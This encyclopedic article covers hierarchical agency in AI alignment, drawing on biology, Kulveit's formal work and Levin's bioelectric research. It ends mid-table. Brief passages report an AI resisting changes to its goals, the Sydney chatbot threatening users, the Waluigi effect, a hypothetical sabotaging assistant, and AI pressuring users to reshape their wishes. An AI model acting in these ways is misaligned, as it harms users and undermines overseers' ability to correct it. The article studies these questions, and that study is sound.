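# Hierarchical and multiscale agency in AI alignment

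## Biological individuality and agents made of other agents

Hierarchical agency, or multiscale agency, is the idea that an agent can consist of smaller agents and can itself be part of a larger one, as cells make up an animal and people make up a state. Two groups have done the most to bring the idea into AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They are the Alignment of Complex Systems group around Jan Kulveit in Prague and the laboratory of Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University in the United States, and both borrow heavily from biology.

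Each cell in a newt's kidney regulates itself, keeping its salt balance and energy supply near a setpoint, a state that a system acts to reach and to restore when something disturbs it. Together, the cells also maintain a setpoint that belongs to none of them individually, the diameter of the kidney tubule. Normally about eight cells cooperate to build a tubule. In experiments that Fankhauser published in 1945, newts with much larger cells built tubules of the same diameter from fewer cells, and at the largest size a single cell bent around itself to form the tube. Watson and Levin (2023), in *The collective intelligence of evolution and development*, take this as a sign that the tissue has an anatomical goal which its cells can reach by different means. Their other example is a rat that learns to press a lever for food. The skin and muscle cells that press the lever get no immediate benefit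 from the food, while the gut-lining cells that do benefit never touched the lever. Only the rat as a whole experiences both the pressing and the benefit, so only the rat can learn to connect them.

If agents can contain other agents, aligning an AI system with a person requires deciding which agent to align, and with what. The person has conflicting drives and belongs to a family, a company and a state with aims of their own. The AI system may also be plural, since one model can run as thousands of copies and a company can organise those copies into teams.

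### What counts as an agent

To answer this, we need a definition of "agent" that does not settle in advance how big an agent is. Kulveit uses one from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, with whom Levin has written, as a working test. Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what a thing will do. To predict a chess computer's next move, one could work it out from the voltages in its circuits (the physical stance), read its program (the design stance), or assume that it wants to win and knows the position, and ask what a good player would do (the intentional stance). For an opponent, the intentional stance is by far the most practical. An agent, on this definition, is a system whose behaviour can be usefully predicted by attributing goals and beliefs to it. An agent that consists of other agents is a superagent, and the agents in it are its subagents. These terms don't imply that either is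 stronger.

A random crowd fails this test. The people crossing a station concourse at rush hour each have a train to catch, and anyone who knows their destinations can predict the flow. Attributing a goal to the crowd would not improve the prediction. If a fire alarm sounds, "the crowd wants to get out" becomes a good prediction, but only as shorthand for what every member wants.

A corporation often passes the test. When a rival cuts its fares, an airline will probably match them, and one can predict this from the airline's goal of keeping its passengers and its belief that lower fares will draw them away, without knowing who works there. The prediction would still hold if the entire staff were replaced. It can fail when the board is feuding, and then it is better to move down a level and ask what each director wants. The result of the test therefore depends on the purpose and the time,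 and it is a matter of degree.

Flocks and schools fall somewhere in between. Three local rules (approach your neighbours, line up with them, avoid collisions) are enough to produce coordinated movement. Yet *The social transmission of stress in animal collectives* notes that fish schools can follow patches of shade even though no fish has information about where the light and dark areas are. *What the flock knows that the birds do not* (2025) simulates a flock in which each bird acts to minimise its own free energy, roughly its prediction error. As the birds organised themselves, a statistical boundary formed around the flock, a set of states through which all influence between inside and outside has to pass. The flock can then be treated as an agent with its own senses and actions, but this does not show that describing it as an agent gives better predictions than tracking the individual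 birds.

Some biologists define agency more strictly than Dennett did. *Motility Control of Symbionts and Organelles by the Eukaryotic Cell* requires an agent to have a clear inside and outside, to be the source of its own activity, and to act on its own norms or goals. A chess computer arguably fails the last requirement, since its programmers chose the goal of winning. Dennett's looser definition is probably more useful for alignment, because a system that reliably acts as if it had a harmful goal is a problem regardless of who gave it the goal.

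### How many organisms become one

Dennett's test can identify a superagent, but it doesn't explain how one forms. Biologists have studied this question under the name "transitions in individuality", evolutionary changes in which formerly independent living things become parts of a new individual and can then reproduce only as parts of it. *The Evolution of Complex Multicellularity in Land Plants* lists four uncontroversial cases: the first protocells, cells with a nucleus, multicellular organisms, and insect colonies with sterile workers.

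Multicellular animals descend from single cells that divided and stayed together. The cells in each cluster came from one founder, so they were genetically identical. Some form of multicellularity has evolved at least 20 times, according to *Testing the coordination hypothesis*.

Mitochondria, the compartments that supply most of a complex cell's energy, descend from a bacterium that was engulfed by another single-celled organism and survived inside it. The two organisms were unrelated, but their descendants have reproduced together for so long that biologists can usually treat the DNA in the nucleus and the mitochondria as one evolutionary unit.

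The standard explanation of both cases relies on natural selection, and its first step is cooperation. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, states the condition with Hamilton's rule. Helping spreads when

*b* × *r*(siblings) > *c* × *r*(offspring),

where *b* is the number of extra siblings that a helper rears, *c* is the number of its own offspring that it gives up, and *r* is its genetic relatedness to each. In a clone of cells both relatednesses equal 1, and the rule shrinks to *b* > *c*. A cell that becomes skin and leaves no descendants still spreads its genes, provided that its sacrifice yields more copies of its sister cells than it would have left itself.

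The next step is to hold down conflict, because clones do not stay identical. Mutations arise as a body grows, and a mutant line of cells that multiplies at the expense of the rest is a cancer. Several arrangements limit the damage:

- **A single-cell bottleneck.** Most animals begin life as one fertilised egg, so every generation starts again with nearly identical cells. A selfish mutation that gets through ends up in every cell of the offspring, where it has no honest neighbours left to exploit.
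- **A separate germ line.** Many animals set aside the cells that will become eggs and sperm early in development. A mutant liver cell may outgrow its neighbours, but its line dies with the body.
- **Policing.** Worker bees, ants and wasps in many species can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Other workers stop them. In complex cells, inheritance of mitochondria from only one parent does similar work, since it keeps rival lines of mitochondria from competing inside one cell.

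Selection then begins to act on the whole body, because the cells within it no longer differ much in how many descendants they can leave, while bodies still differ and pass their differences on. This allows selection to produce organs and behaviours that benefit the body but harm its cells.

*Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity* (2024) compared organisms from several independent origins of multicellularity. Those that set aside a germ line early had more types of cell, though not more cells. Those with a strict single-cell bottleneck had neither more cells nor more cell types than organisms that reproduce by splitting. This weakens the case for the bottleneck, at least as a route to complexity. Evidence from insects supports the theory better. According to *Multicellularity in animals*, colonies with fully sterile workers evolved only where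 a queen mated with one male for life, which makes a worker as closely related to its siblings as to its own offspring.

Biologists also dispute the order of the steps. The biologist Jacobus Boomsma has argued that conflict played almost no part at the origin of these transitions, because they happened only where relatedness had already removed it. Bourke agrees about multicellularity, but adds that earlier transitions had already brought selfish genes and rival organelles under control. Bourke disagrees about insect colonies, because daughters could have gained by replacing the founding queen. "Cooperate, then suppress conflict" is therefore a simplification, and in animals the conflict that mattered seems to have come mostly after the origin.

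### Coordination before selection

Selection on whole bodies can explain bottlenecks and germ lines only if whole bodies already exist, but bottlenecks and germ lines are among the features that make a body a unit. Watson, Levin and Buckley (2022) call this a chicken-and-egg problem in *Design for an Individual*. Some biologists answer that the environment can provide the first groups. Microbes that grow in mats around separate reed stems already live in groups, and some groups die out while others colonise empty stems, so selection among groups can begin before any group has adapted to it. Watson and colleagues reply that this depends on the environment happening to be suitable, and that the microbes might just as well evolve to disperse.

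Their own account starts from the relationships among the parts. Imagine two cells that can each either feed or breed, and that do well only if they divide the labour:

| | Neighbour feeds | Neighbour breeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Cell feeds** | both do badly | both do well |
| **Cell breeds** | both do well | both do badly |

Logicians call this pattern exclusive-or. Neither feeding nor breeding is good for a cell in itself, because the better choice is always the opposite of its neighbour's. A cell's success therefore depends on a property of the pair, that its members differ. By contrast, when every extra bit of effort by a cell helps the group, even with diminishing returns, more effort is always better. Selection on single cells already favours it, so the group adds nothing to the explanation of which trait wins.

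Division of labour creates a puzzle about heredity, though. A group that grows from one cell starts with identical members, which fail at this game if they all act alike. If the group grows from a mixture of cells, its members compete. One solution is for cells to inherit the rule "do what your neighbour is not doing", which succeeds whichever role the neighbour takes. Animals use this solution, with cells that share one genome but take up different roles in response to signals. Cells with mitochondria use another, in which the parts stay different but reproduce in step.

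Watson and colleagues use an analogy with neural networks to explain how such relationships could evolve before there is any selection on groups. Neural networks learn by adjusting the connections between simple units. In Hebbian learning, a connection strengthens when the two units it joins are active together, and the network as a whole improves without any reward for its overall performance. Watson and colleagues describe a 2019 simulation by Power in which an ecosystem did something similar. Power set up competition between species to encode the rules of a Sudoku puzzle, so that species representing two sixes in the same row, for example, harmed each other. Selection acted only on individuals, through traits that changed how strongly species affected one another, while repeated shocks reset the populations. Over evolutionary time, many of these ecosystems came to settle into solutions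 to puzzles that people find very hard.

The ecosystem did not become an individual, because it never reproduced as a whole and its species went on reproducing separately. Watson and colleagues hypothesize that it lacked depth, in the sense that a neural network needs a hidden layer to compute exclusive-or. By analogy, some cells would have to commit to a role first and then steer others, as happens in an embryo. Separate models had shown several parts of this process, but none had combined them.

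*An ability to respond begins with inner alignment* (Tissot, Levin and colleagues, 2024) models how many small agents can become a larger one. Each simulated unit could only choose between two actions to lower its own stress. Levin uses "stress" to mean a system's response to the gap between its current state and its setpoint (*Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*). The model added positive feedback on the timing of the units' responses, which tended to synchronize them. Quite suddenly, groups began to respond to outside stresses as single units had before, and the system became measurably better at solving problems. This is probably because a unit that switches alone conflicts with neighbours that have not switched, whereas a group that switches together can reach states that no series of single moves would reach.

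The result is suggestive but narrow, because Tissot and colleagues gave the small units agency at the outset. The model shows agency moving up a level, but it doesn't address how agency originates. The link to evolution is a proposal that cells which synchronise their division might become a reproductive unit in a similar way. In the paper's title, "inner alignment" means that the parts of a group act in step. AI researchers use the same phrase for whether the goals a model acquires in training match the objective it was trained on.

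### Two ways of counting individuals

Evolutionary biologists identify individuals by what reproduces and what selection acts on. Rainey, a microbiologist, defines a transition in individuality by parts that come to share a reproductive fate. Kulveit and Levin identify individuals by what pursues goals. A newt is an individual by either criterion, but the two criteria don't always pick out the same things. A mule looks for food and avoids danger, but it is almost always sterile. A virus particle belongs to a lineage that varies and evolves, but chemistry is enough to predict its behavior without attributing beliefs or desires to it.

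Genetic uniformity does not determine whether something is an individual either. Watson and colleagues point to flatworms that reproduce by tearing themselves in two and so build up genetic differences among their cells, yet each worm develops and behaves as one animal. A bacterial colony can be genetically uniform without being an organism. In *Individuality and Selection Redux*, Prieto disputes the common assumption in evolutionary theory that selection can act only on individuals.

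Watson and Levin conjecture that the relationships that make a group a unit of selection also let it integrate information and act as a self. If they are right, alignment researchers can borrow a good deal directly from evolutionary theory. Until someone shows this, researchers need to check whether each borrowed idea concerns units of selection or selves.

After the transition to multicellular life, a body's cells hardly count as units of selection, but they still regulate themselves and solve problems, and the body depends on their doing so. The body is therefore one unit in evolutionary terms, but it has goal-directed agents at two levels, the cells and the whole. The bottleneck and the germ line restrain conflict among the cells by controlling which of them reproduce. A company or a team of AI agents can pursue a goal without ever reproducing as a unit, so it lacks this protection and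 needs another way to restrain conflict among its members. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) describes one possible way, in which a collective shapes the information that reaches its members until cooperation is the best option each of them sees. This works faster than natural selection, but it serves the collective's interests, which may differ from those of its members.

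## Kulveit's hierarchical agency and the attempts to formalise it

Kulveit's group, the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, is most concerned with companies, states and teams of AI systems. When it introduced itself in 2022, it started from the "alignment interface", the boundary between two systems with different goals, such as an AI system and its developers, or the developers and their government. Most alignment research picks a single interface, typically the one between the first very powerful AI and its creators, and assumes that the others are separate problems or that the AI will solve them later. The group thought it quite likely that the problems are coupled. For example, if developers align a system that is good at modelling and persuading people, the result will probably affect politics and geopolitics too.

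Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, rejected this picture in a comment on the announcement. He argued that the interface between developers and one AI is far harder and more lethal than any other, and that skill at the political interfaces has almost nothing to do with it. Someone on the group's side replied that the disagreement came from an assumption about continuity. If AI improves gradually, no single system gains a decisive advantage, and politics will already be strange by the time the technical problem becomes acute. Another commenter, who shared Yudkowsky's reaction, doubted that continuity was the crux. That doubt may be right, since one interface could be the deadliest even if all of them are coupled. But the group also argues that a person is not a single agent with consistent goals, and this argument applies even to one person and one AI.

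### The missing mathematics

Game theory describes agents at the same level, such as two firms or two countries. The group wanted a "vertical game theory" for the relationship between a superagent and its subagents. In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), written as a conversation with the AI model Claude, Kulveit claims that this mathematics is a critical missing piece in AI alignment.

Kulveit compares the current understanding of hierarchical agency to game theory before John von Neumann. Generals, gamblers and moralists all knew something about threats and cooperation, but few would have expected mathematics to help. The same few concepts later turned out to apply in all their fields. Kulveit suspects that cults, office politics and inner conflict also share a structure that nobody has yet written down.

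A suitable theory would have to use the same type of object at every level, so that a whole made of agents is itself an agent and can be part of a larger one, through any number of levels. These objects must have goals and beliefs, and agents at different levels must be able to hold different beliefs. Some goals must concern other levels, as when a corporation wants more loyal employees or a country wants more patriotic citizens.

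Cults show why goals about other levels matter. A cult takes agency away from its members, and devoted members can be easier to predict as instruments of the cult than as people with plans of their own. The members still approve of what they are doing, because the cult has changed what they want. A model that only checks whether everyone gets what they currently want therefore won't detect the loss of agency.

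Social choice theory, the mathematics of voting, fails these requirements. It combines individual preferences into a collective decision, which is not an agent, and it takes the voters' preferences as given, so it can't easily express a collective that reshapes its voters. Mechanism design studies rules, such as auction formats, that lead self-interested participants to a desired result. It does allow influence to run downwards, from the rules to the participants, but the two are different types of object, and only the participants have goals.

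Markets come closer, since traders both set prices and respond to them. In an interview with Filan (2024), *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit objected that buying and selling is too limited a form of interaction. People in a real group also make deals on the side, and a pure market may drive out members with less computing power. Filan pointed out that one model of the mind as an internal auction avoids driving bidders out by giving each of them an income, so that even an unlucky bidder eventually gets another turn. Kulveit also considered Cartesian frames, Scott Garrabrant's flexible way of dividing a world into an agent and its environment. They represent what an agent can do, but not what it wants.

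### Active inference

Kulveit prefers to start from active inference, a theory that Karl Friston and others developed in neuroscience. On this theory, a brain constantly predicts its sensory inputs and works to reduce the error in its predictions, either by changing its model of the world or by changing the world. Someone who predicts that they will soon be holding a cup of tea can either drop the prediction or reach for the cup.

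A system that only reduced prediction error would have no goal beyond finding a predictable environment. To account for other goals, the theory adds "fixed priors", predictions that never update. For example, if body temperature falls below the predicted level, the brain cannot revise this prediction, so the error persists until the person warms up. A fixed prior thus works like a setpoint. The brain can learn other goals from it, such as the expectation of wearing a sweater outdoors.

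This appeals to Kulveit because it expresses goals and beliefs as the same type of thing at every level of the system. In the versions closest to neuroscience, control and predictions also flow up and down between levels. A theory of superagents and subagents needs roughly this structure.

Filan was not convinced that one type is enough for both beliefs and desires, because a belief should change to fit the world, while a desire should lead someone to change the world. Someone who wants a cup of tea, for example, should not be satisfied by a photograph of one. Kulveit replied that the brain treats the desired future state as given and infers which muscle movements would most probably accompany it, much as it infers what the eyes will see next. Kulveit granted that neuroscientists still dispute whether the same equations govern perception and action, and described active inference only as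 a hopeful place to start in formalising hierarchical agency.

### What the theory is for

One intended use is understanding conflict within an AI system. Training can leave a model with one tendency to help the user and another to avoid harm, and developers would like to know how the combination will behave, especially if the model helps to prepare its own later training. Kulveit's example is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users and told a *New York Times* journalist to leave his wife. Kulveit doesn't dispute the common view that Sydney was misaligned, but notes that it also served some of the conflicting wishes it had been given. Microsoft wanted it to be engaging, and the journalist wanted a good story and got one. When instructions conflict and nothing specifies how to resolve this, almost any behaviour is aligned with some of them.

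People have conflicting wishes too, which leads to what Kulveit calls the self-unalignment problem. The group's toy model represents a person as several parts that want different things but share a picture of the world, with a procedure, such as voting, for turning those wants into action. "Aligned with the person" can then mean several things. If someone wants both to smoke and to quit, an assistant could buy the cigarettes, hide them, or influence the person until one of the wishes disappears. The group worried most about the last option, because a more consistent user might be easier to serve, so an AI that serves its user well might pressure people to become more consistent.

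Kulveit's most ambitious hope is to define precisely what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts. Some people seem to run an internal dictatorship that suppresses many of their motives, while others look for arrangements acceptable to all of them. A family that works well makes its members more able to pursue their own aims. Kulveit would like a formula that distinguishes these kinder arrangements from a cult.

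The question also applies to institutions. Companies and states treat people well partly because they need them, and that need may shrink as AI takes over more of the work. Kulveit compares this with countries that live off oil or diamonds and can neglect their citizens. Filan objected that Norway and Australia are rich in resources and democratic. Kulveit replied that countries that had good institutions before they became wealthy may turn out differently. If so, it also matters whether good institutions are in place before AI takes over more of the work.

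### Agents as probability distributions

The most developed formal result is in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026). As in active inference, an agent is a probability distribution over outcomes, and it favours the outcomes to which it gives high probability. Its welfare when an outcome occurs is the logarithm of the probability it gave that outcome (the log score). Lee and colleagues chose this measure because developers train language models to maximise the log-probability of text.

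Agents combine by logarithmic pooling, which multiplies their distributions, each raised to a weight, and rescales the result to sum to one:

*P*(*o*) = *P*₁(*o*)^*β*₁ × … × *P*ₙ(*o*)^*β*ₙ / *Z*,

where *o* is an outcome, the weights *β* sum to one, and *Z* does the rescaling. The choice suits neural networks. A language model gives each possible next word a score and converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, so adding two sets of scores multiplies the corresponding probabilities. The alternative is linear pooling, which takes a weighted average of the probabilities. That amounts to drawing lots for which agent decides.

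An agent benefits from joining a group if its expected log score is higher under the group's distribution than under its own. Suppose a writing assistant contains two equally weighted drives. Both strongly favour a plain answer, but one also somewhat favours jokes and the other warnings.

| | Plain answer | With a joke | With a warning | Expected log score of each drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Joking drive alone** | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | −0.375 |
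| **Warning drive alone** | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | −0.375 |
| **Logarithmic pool** | 0.918 | 0.041 | 0.041 | −0.360 |
| **Linear pool** | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.417 |

With equal weights, the logarithmic pool takes the square root of the product of the two drives' probabilities for each outcome. This gives 0.90 for the plain answer and √(0.08 × 0.02) = 0.04 for each of the others. These add up to 0.98, and dividing each by that total gives the pool in the table. Both drives gain, because each lowers the probability of the outcome the other favours, and most of the freed probability goes to the outcome they agree on. Linear pooling instead keeps the plain answer at 0.90 and gives each drive more of the outcome it favours least.

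Lee and colleagues show that an agent's gain equals

*H*(*P*ᵢ) − *H*(*P*) − KL(*P* ‖ *P*ᵢ),

where *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the group's distribution has moved from the agent's own. An agent therefore gains only if the group is more certain than the agent was, by enough to outweigh their differences. In the example, entropy falls by about 0.036 and the divergence costs 0.020, which leaves a gain of 0.016.

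This explains why linear pooling can never benefit some members without hurting others, which Lee and colleagues prove for any number of agents and outcomes. When different distributions are averaged, the result is never less uncertain than the members are on average, so the gains cannot all be positive.

Logarithmic pooling fails in the same way when there are only two outcomes. If one agent gives the first outcome a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.6, pooling them with equal weights gives about 0.79. The less confident agent gains, but the more confident one loses. Other weights don't help, since the pool always lies between the two probabilities. With three or more outcomes, there are groups of any size in which every member gains, but there are also sets of agents for which no choice of weights achieves this.

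On this measure of welfare, the joking drive would score highest if the assistant gave a plain answer every time, even though the drive's own distribution includes jokes 8% of the time. This is odd if the distribution represents what the drive wants. "Benefit" here means making an agent's favourite outcome more certain, which is only one part of what people mean by being well treated.

The theory does well on Kulveit's requirement about type, because a pool of distributions is itself a distribution. Replacing a member with subagents that pool to it leaves the whole unchanged, so one can repeat the construction through any number of levels. The theory is also relevant to kindness, since Lee and colleagues prove that an agent can gain from joining a group while one of its own subagents loses, just as a merger can benefit a department but harm one of its teams.

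But the theory covers a single time step, in which nobody learns or changes. Its agents have preferences about outcomes but not about one another, so it cannot represent a company that wants its staff to be more loyal. It also fails to capture what is wrong with a cult, because once the members have adopted the cult's distribution as their own, the theory assigns each of them the same welfare inside the group as outside it.

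### Which parts are real

Lee and colleagues also prove that any agent can be split into any number of distinct subagents. For example, an assistant that helps 80% of the time, refuses 10% of the time and sabotages the task 10% of the time is equivalent to an equally weighted pool of a saboteur and a helper. The saboteur helps, refuses and sabotages with probabilities of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80, and the helper with probabilities of about 0.983, 0.015 and 0.002. Being able to split the assistant this way is no reason to think that it contains a saboteur.

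Requiring every subagent to benefit would rule out this particular split, because the saboteur loses heavily, but it would not leave a single correct answer. Welfare varies smoothly with the probabilities, so if one split benefits every subagent, slightly adjusting the subagents gives infinitely many others that do too.

A commenter on the group's 2022 announcement had made a similar point about the layers of a neural network. A three-layer network can be described as one agent or as three agents that pass messages to each other, and the training process is the same either way. The commenter then imagined a network in which each layer specialises in one task, such as helping people or manipulating them, and training changes only the layer responsible for each reward. The layers would then acquire different values, so describing them as three agents would be informative. This suggests looking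 for subagents in how a network learned, as well as in the probabilities it produces.

The same ambiguity affects the paper's best-known application, the "Waluigi effect", named after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's games. Users of language models have found that training a model to be helpful, for example, can make it easier to elicit a hostile persona. Suppose that developers give more weight to a benevolent "Luigi" component but keep the model's overall behaviour very close to what it was, as they often do to preserve its abilities. Lee and colleagues prove that at least one component opposed to Luigi must then gain weight to offset this, unless other components on Luigi's side lose weight.

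They also prove that, for the same small amount of overall change, drawing Waluigi out and then suppressing it reduces bad outcomes more than strengthening Luigi alone. Both results are approximations for small changes. Lee and colleagues add that the components need not match any persona or circuit that a researcher could find in a real model, so the theorems can't establish that a given model contains a Waluigi unless someone first finds the components by other means.

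### When a group is itself an agent

A reviewer of Kulveit's post argued that the basic question is when a set of agents can count as one, partly because a good answer might let alignment researchers treat people as single agents after all. In the reviewer's toy model, a choice counts as intentional if some combination of beliefs and preferences would make it the uniquely best option.

Suppose two players can each choose heads, tails or a coin flip, and both flip. Each player's choice makes sense individually. In a game of matching pennies, for example, a player who wants the two coins to match and believes that the other will counter any deliberate choice does best by flipping. But the pair's choice does not make sense as that of a single agent, because two coin flips produce the four possible results equally often, so at least one deliberate combination would serve the pair just as well,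 whatever it wanted. If both players deliberately choose heads, the pair's choice does make sense as that of a single agent, since the pair might want two heads.

The model shows that agency in the parts does not guarantee agency in the whole. However, its test is very lenient, since two strangers who both happen to choose heads also pass, even though attributing a shared goal to them would not help predict what they do next. The reviewer called the model extremely simplistic and thought a full theory would first need a better account of single agents.

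Active inference researchers approach the question through Markov blankets, statistical boundaries like the one that formed around the simulated flock. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) gives conditions under which a group of interacting agents can be treated as a single agent. The agents must affect one another only through their boundaries. The outward-facing parts of those boundaries then form the group's boundary, and the inward-facing parts become its internal workings.

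A group can meet such conditions without our knowing what it believes or wants. Waade, Olesen and colleagues (2025), in *As One and Many*, treated finding this out as a problem for psychology. They simulated a group of active-inference agents with a fixed boundary and had the group repeatedly choose among three gambling options with different probabilities of paying out. They then fitted an active-inference model to the group's choices, as a psychologist would for a human subject, and compared it with the models they had given the members. Even in this simple case, the relation between the two was not straightforward, so one cannot simply infer a group's preferences from those of its members.

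This is close to what Kulveit asked for, since the group and its members have the same kind of model and an observer can measure both. But Waade and colleagues built the group's boundary into the simulation, so it does not show how a group acquires one. The task also did not require the group to have goals about its members.

Kulveit's own formal work has concentrated on agents at the same level. *Free-Energy Equilibria* (Hyland, Gavenčiak et al., 2024), which Kulveit co-wrote, describes agents with limited reasoning power that try to bring their expected future close to their preferred one, and defines equilibria among them. These ideas could be used to build a vertical theory, but the paper's game theory is still horizontal. *A Collective Variational Principle Unifying Bayesian Inference, Game Theory, and Thermodynamics* (2026) extends a similar approach to coalitions, with a measure of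 how much each coalition contributes beyond what its smaller groupings already do. This measure could help to identify which groups matter, but it does not describe a coalition as an agent with beliefs.

### Coalitions and composite minds

Ngo, who co-wrote the paper on logarithmic pooling, shares Kulveit's aim but prefers the word "coalitional" to "hierarchical", because a theory can be hierarchical without applying the same description at every scale. It might, for example, have three layers that each do something different. Coalitions usually consist of smaller coalitions, such as a political alliance made up of parties that each contain factions. In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo applies the idea to the goals of a single AI. Ngo had argued that greater intelligence pushes an AI to reduce its many goals to one simple goal. However, the AI might resist this because keeping its present goals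 usually helps it achieve them.

Some readers of Kulveit's post doubted that one description can fit every scale. One pointed out that in physics the rules can change completely between small and large systems, and the behaviour of the parts is often a poor guide to that of the whole. Another noted that game theory usually assumes a fixed set of players, whereas firms and states form, merge and dissolve. A theory that included these events would come closer to the biology of transitions in individuality.

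One commenter objected more basically that several agents are a very poor model of one human mind. The commenter said that the idea has always been more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists, and that it isn't very useful. They expected it to also be a poor model of the first generally capable AI systems, whose separate components wouldn't behave much like agents.

Kulveit expects those systems to be composite, much as a human mind is. As an example of a weak superagent, Kulveit gave a university's tea appreciation society. Kulveit also argued that the theory, unlike psychology, is meant to specify how an AI's values may change. If a model were told in plain English to become less surprised by what it reads, the result would depend on how it interprets "surprised", which heavy training could distort. A mathematical definition of surprise would be more stable, and Kulveit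 wants rules about changing values to be equally precise.

That is a good reason to want a formal theory, but it doesn't answer the objection. A precise rule for treating the parts of a mind fairly is useful only if one can tell what the parts are. One can use the intentional stance to find out, by checking whether assigning separate goals to the parts predicts a person's or a model's behaviour better than assigning one set of goals to the whole. If it doesn't, the theory could still apply to companies and states, whose members are plainly agents.

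## Levin's cognitive light cone and its use in AI alignment

Levin works mainly with frogs and flatworms, in which an experimenter can check whether a whole body has goals that its parts lack. *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (Levin, 2019) proposes a measure called the "cognitive light cone" for comparing agents as different as a cell and a person. An agent's cognitive light cone is the size, in space and time, of the largest goal it can pursue. The term comes from physics, where the light cone of an event contains everything that the event could influence or that could have influenced it, given that nothing travels faster than light.

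Levin's first definition of the cognitive light cone mentioned the events that a system can measure, but Lyons, Pio-Lopez and Levin (2026), in *From Cancer to AI Alignment*, specify that the cone is the scale of the system's setpoints, however far its sensors or limbs extend. An astronomer can photograph a galaxy a billion light years away, but the galaxy lies outside the astronomer's cone because the astronomer has no plans for it.

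A single cell's goals concern its own acidity, energy and food, over microns and minutes. A dog remembers a great deal, but in Levin's view it can't be made to care about what will happen several miles away or in two weeks. People plan decades ahead, and some work towards things they won't live to see. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, contrast a bacterium that tracks the local sugar concentration with a person who tries to stabilise world food prices over the coming century. They add that a cone has dimensions besides space and time, such as the complexity of a goal and the variety of means for reaching it, and that a cone can grow in one dimension without growing in the others. A honeybee, for example, navigates over long distances but doesn't look far ahead.

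Levin called the measure semi-quantitative. It is still closer to a diagram than to the kind of formula that Kulveit wants.

### How cells hold a goal that no cell holds

If an axolotl, a kind of salamander, loses any part of a leg, the remaining cells rebuild exactly what is missing and then stop. The length of a leg is far too large to be a target for any one cell. Levin calls such a body a multiscale competency architecture because its parts solve their own problems at every level. Molecular networks regulate a cell's chemistry, the cell finds food and moves around obstacles, and the tissue corrects the shape of the limb. The higher level changes each cell's surroundings, rather than directing the cell, so that the easiest thing for the cell to do also helps restore the limb.

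Two older experiments count against the idea that each cell just follows a fixed growth rule set off by the wound. In 1956, Farinella-Ferruzza described amphibians with a tail grafted onto the flank. The tail slowly turned into a limb, and the cells at its tip became fingers although nothing had injured them. In the other experiment, researchers altered tadpoles so that their eyes and jaws started in the wrong places. The organs took unusual paths and stopped when they had formed a largely normal frog face, whereas a fixed sequence of movements would have left the frogs deformed.

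Levin's explanation is electrical. Every cell keeps a voltage across its outer membrane, and channels called gap junctions let ions and other small molecules pass directly between neighbouring cells. Each cell's voltage therefore affects its neighbours, and a sheet of connected cells can settle into a stable pattern of voltages. This pattern serves as the tissue's setpoint, although each cell responds only to local signals. In tadpoles, voltage-sensitive dyes reveal an "electric face" that marks where the organs of the face will form. In *Bioelectric networks*, Levin (2023) calls these networks "cognitive glue", a term he also applies to other signals that make parts act towards goals of the whole.

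If voltages store the setpoint, changing them should change what the body builds. Flatworms are convenient for testing this because a fragment from the middle of a worm normally grows a new head at one end and a new tail at the other. *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* describes how Oviedo and colleagues briefly blocked the gap junctions in such fragments, which then grew into worms with a head at each end. When the researchers cut these worms again in plain water, long after the drug was gone, the worms regrew two heads, and they continued to do so in later rounds of cutting. *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies*, a study of another flatworm species, reports that octanol, a common blocker, becomes undetectable after a few hours of washing and does not alter the worm's gene sequences.

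Gap junctions carry molecules besides ions, so this experiment alone doesn't prove that voltage was responsible. But a drug that shifted the cells' voltage by letting chloride through their membranes also produced two-headed worms, and one that shifted it in the opposite direction produced worms with no head. Voltage is therefore probably at least part of the stored pattern.

*Alignment Is to a Virtual Governor* (2026) describes treated worms that looked normal, with one head, but could grow either one head or two when researchers cut them again. The treatment had changed what these worms would grow next without changing their present anatomy, which is good evidence that the two are separate.

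### Cancer as a smaller self

Levin explains cancer as the result of a cell losing touch with the larger pattern and falling back on goals of its own size. He treats a tumour as a loss of information, whereas evolutionary biologists treat it as a failure to control conflict. A healthy liver cell is as self-interested as a cancer cell, but the self it maintains is the whole organ. Cancer cells, as Lyons and colleagues put it, "just have smaller selves". A disconnected cell treats the rest of the body as a place to take food from and dump waste in. Its time horizon also shrinks, from the decades over which tissues maintain a body to the months in which a tumour may kill its host and itself.

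This account predicts that electrical signals can cause or prevent tumours while the genes stay the same. Chernet and Levin (2013), in *Transmembrane voltage potential is an essential cellular parameter*, tested whether they can prevent them. They gave frog embryos one of four cancer-causing genes. The cells that went on to form tumour-like growths were depolarised (their interiors were less negative than normal) before any growth was visible. When Chernet and Levin made cells produce extra ion channels that restored the normal voltage, significantly fewer growths appeared. They traced the effect to a voltage-sensitive transporter that moves butyrate, a substance that influences which genes are active.

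Chernet, Adams and colleagues (2016) later measured this effect in *Use of genetically encoded, light-gated ion translocators to control tumorigenesis*. They gave embryos a cancer gene and a light-sensitive protein that makes a cell's interior more negative. After 24 hours of flashing light, 32% fewer embryos developed tumours than without the light. A second protein, which moves different ions by a different mechanism, gave almost the same reduction (31%), so the voltage itself is the likely cause. When the researchers switched on the light only after tumours had formed, the tumours returned to normal tissue in 31% more embryos than without the light.

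These results support a role for voltage, but they don't show that tumours begin when cells become disconnected. Chernet, Fields and Levin (2015), in *Long-range gap junctional signaling controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis in Xenopus laevis embryos*, found something close to the opposite. A dye that can pass through gap junctions spread from the tumour into the surrounding tissue in all five embryos that they examined. They then changed the junctions in different parts of the embryo:

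| Change to gap junctions | Effect on share of embryos with tumours |
|---|---|
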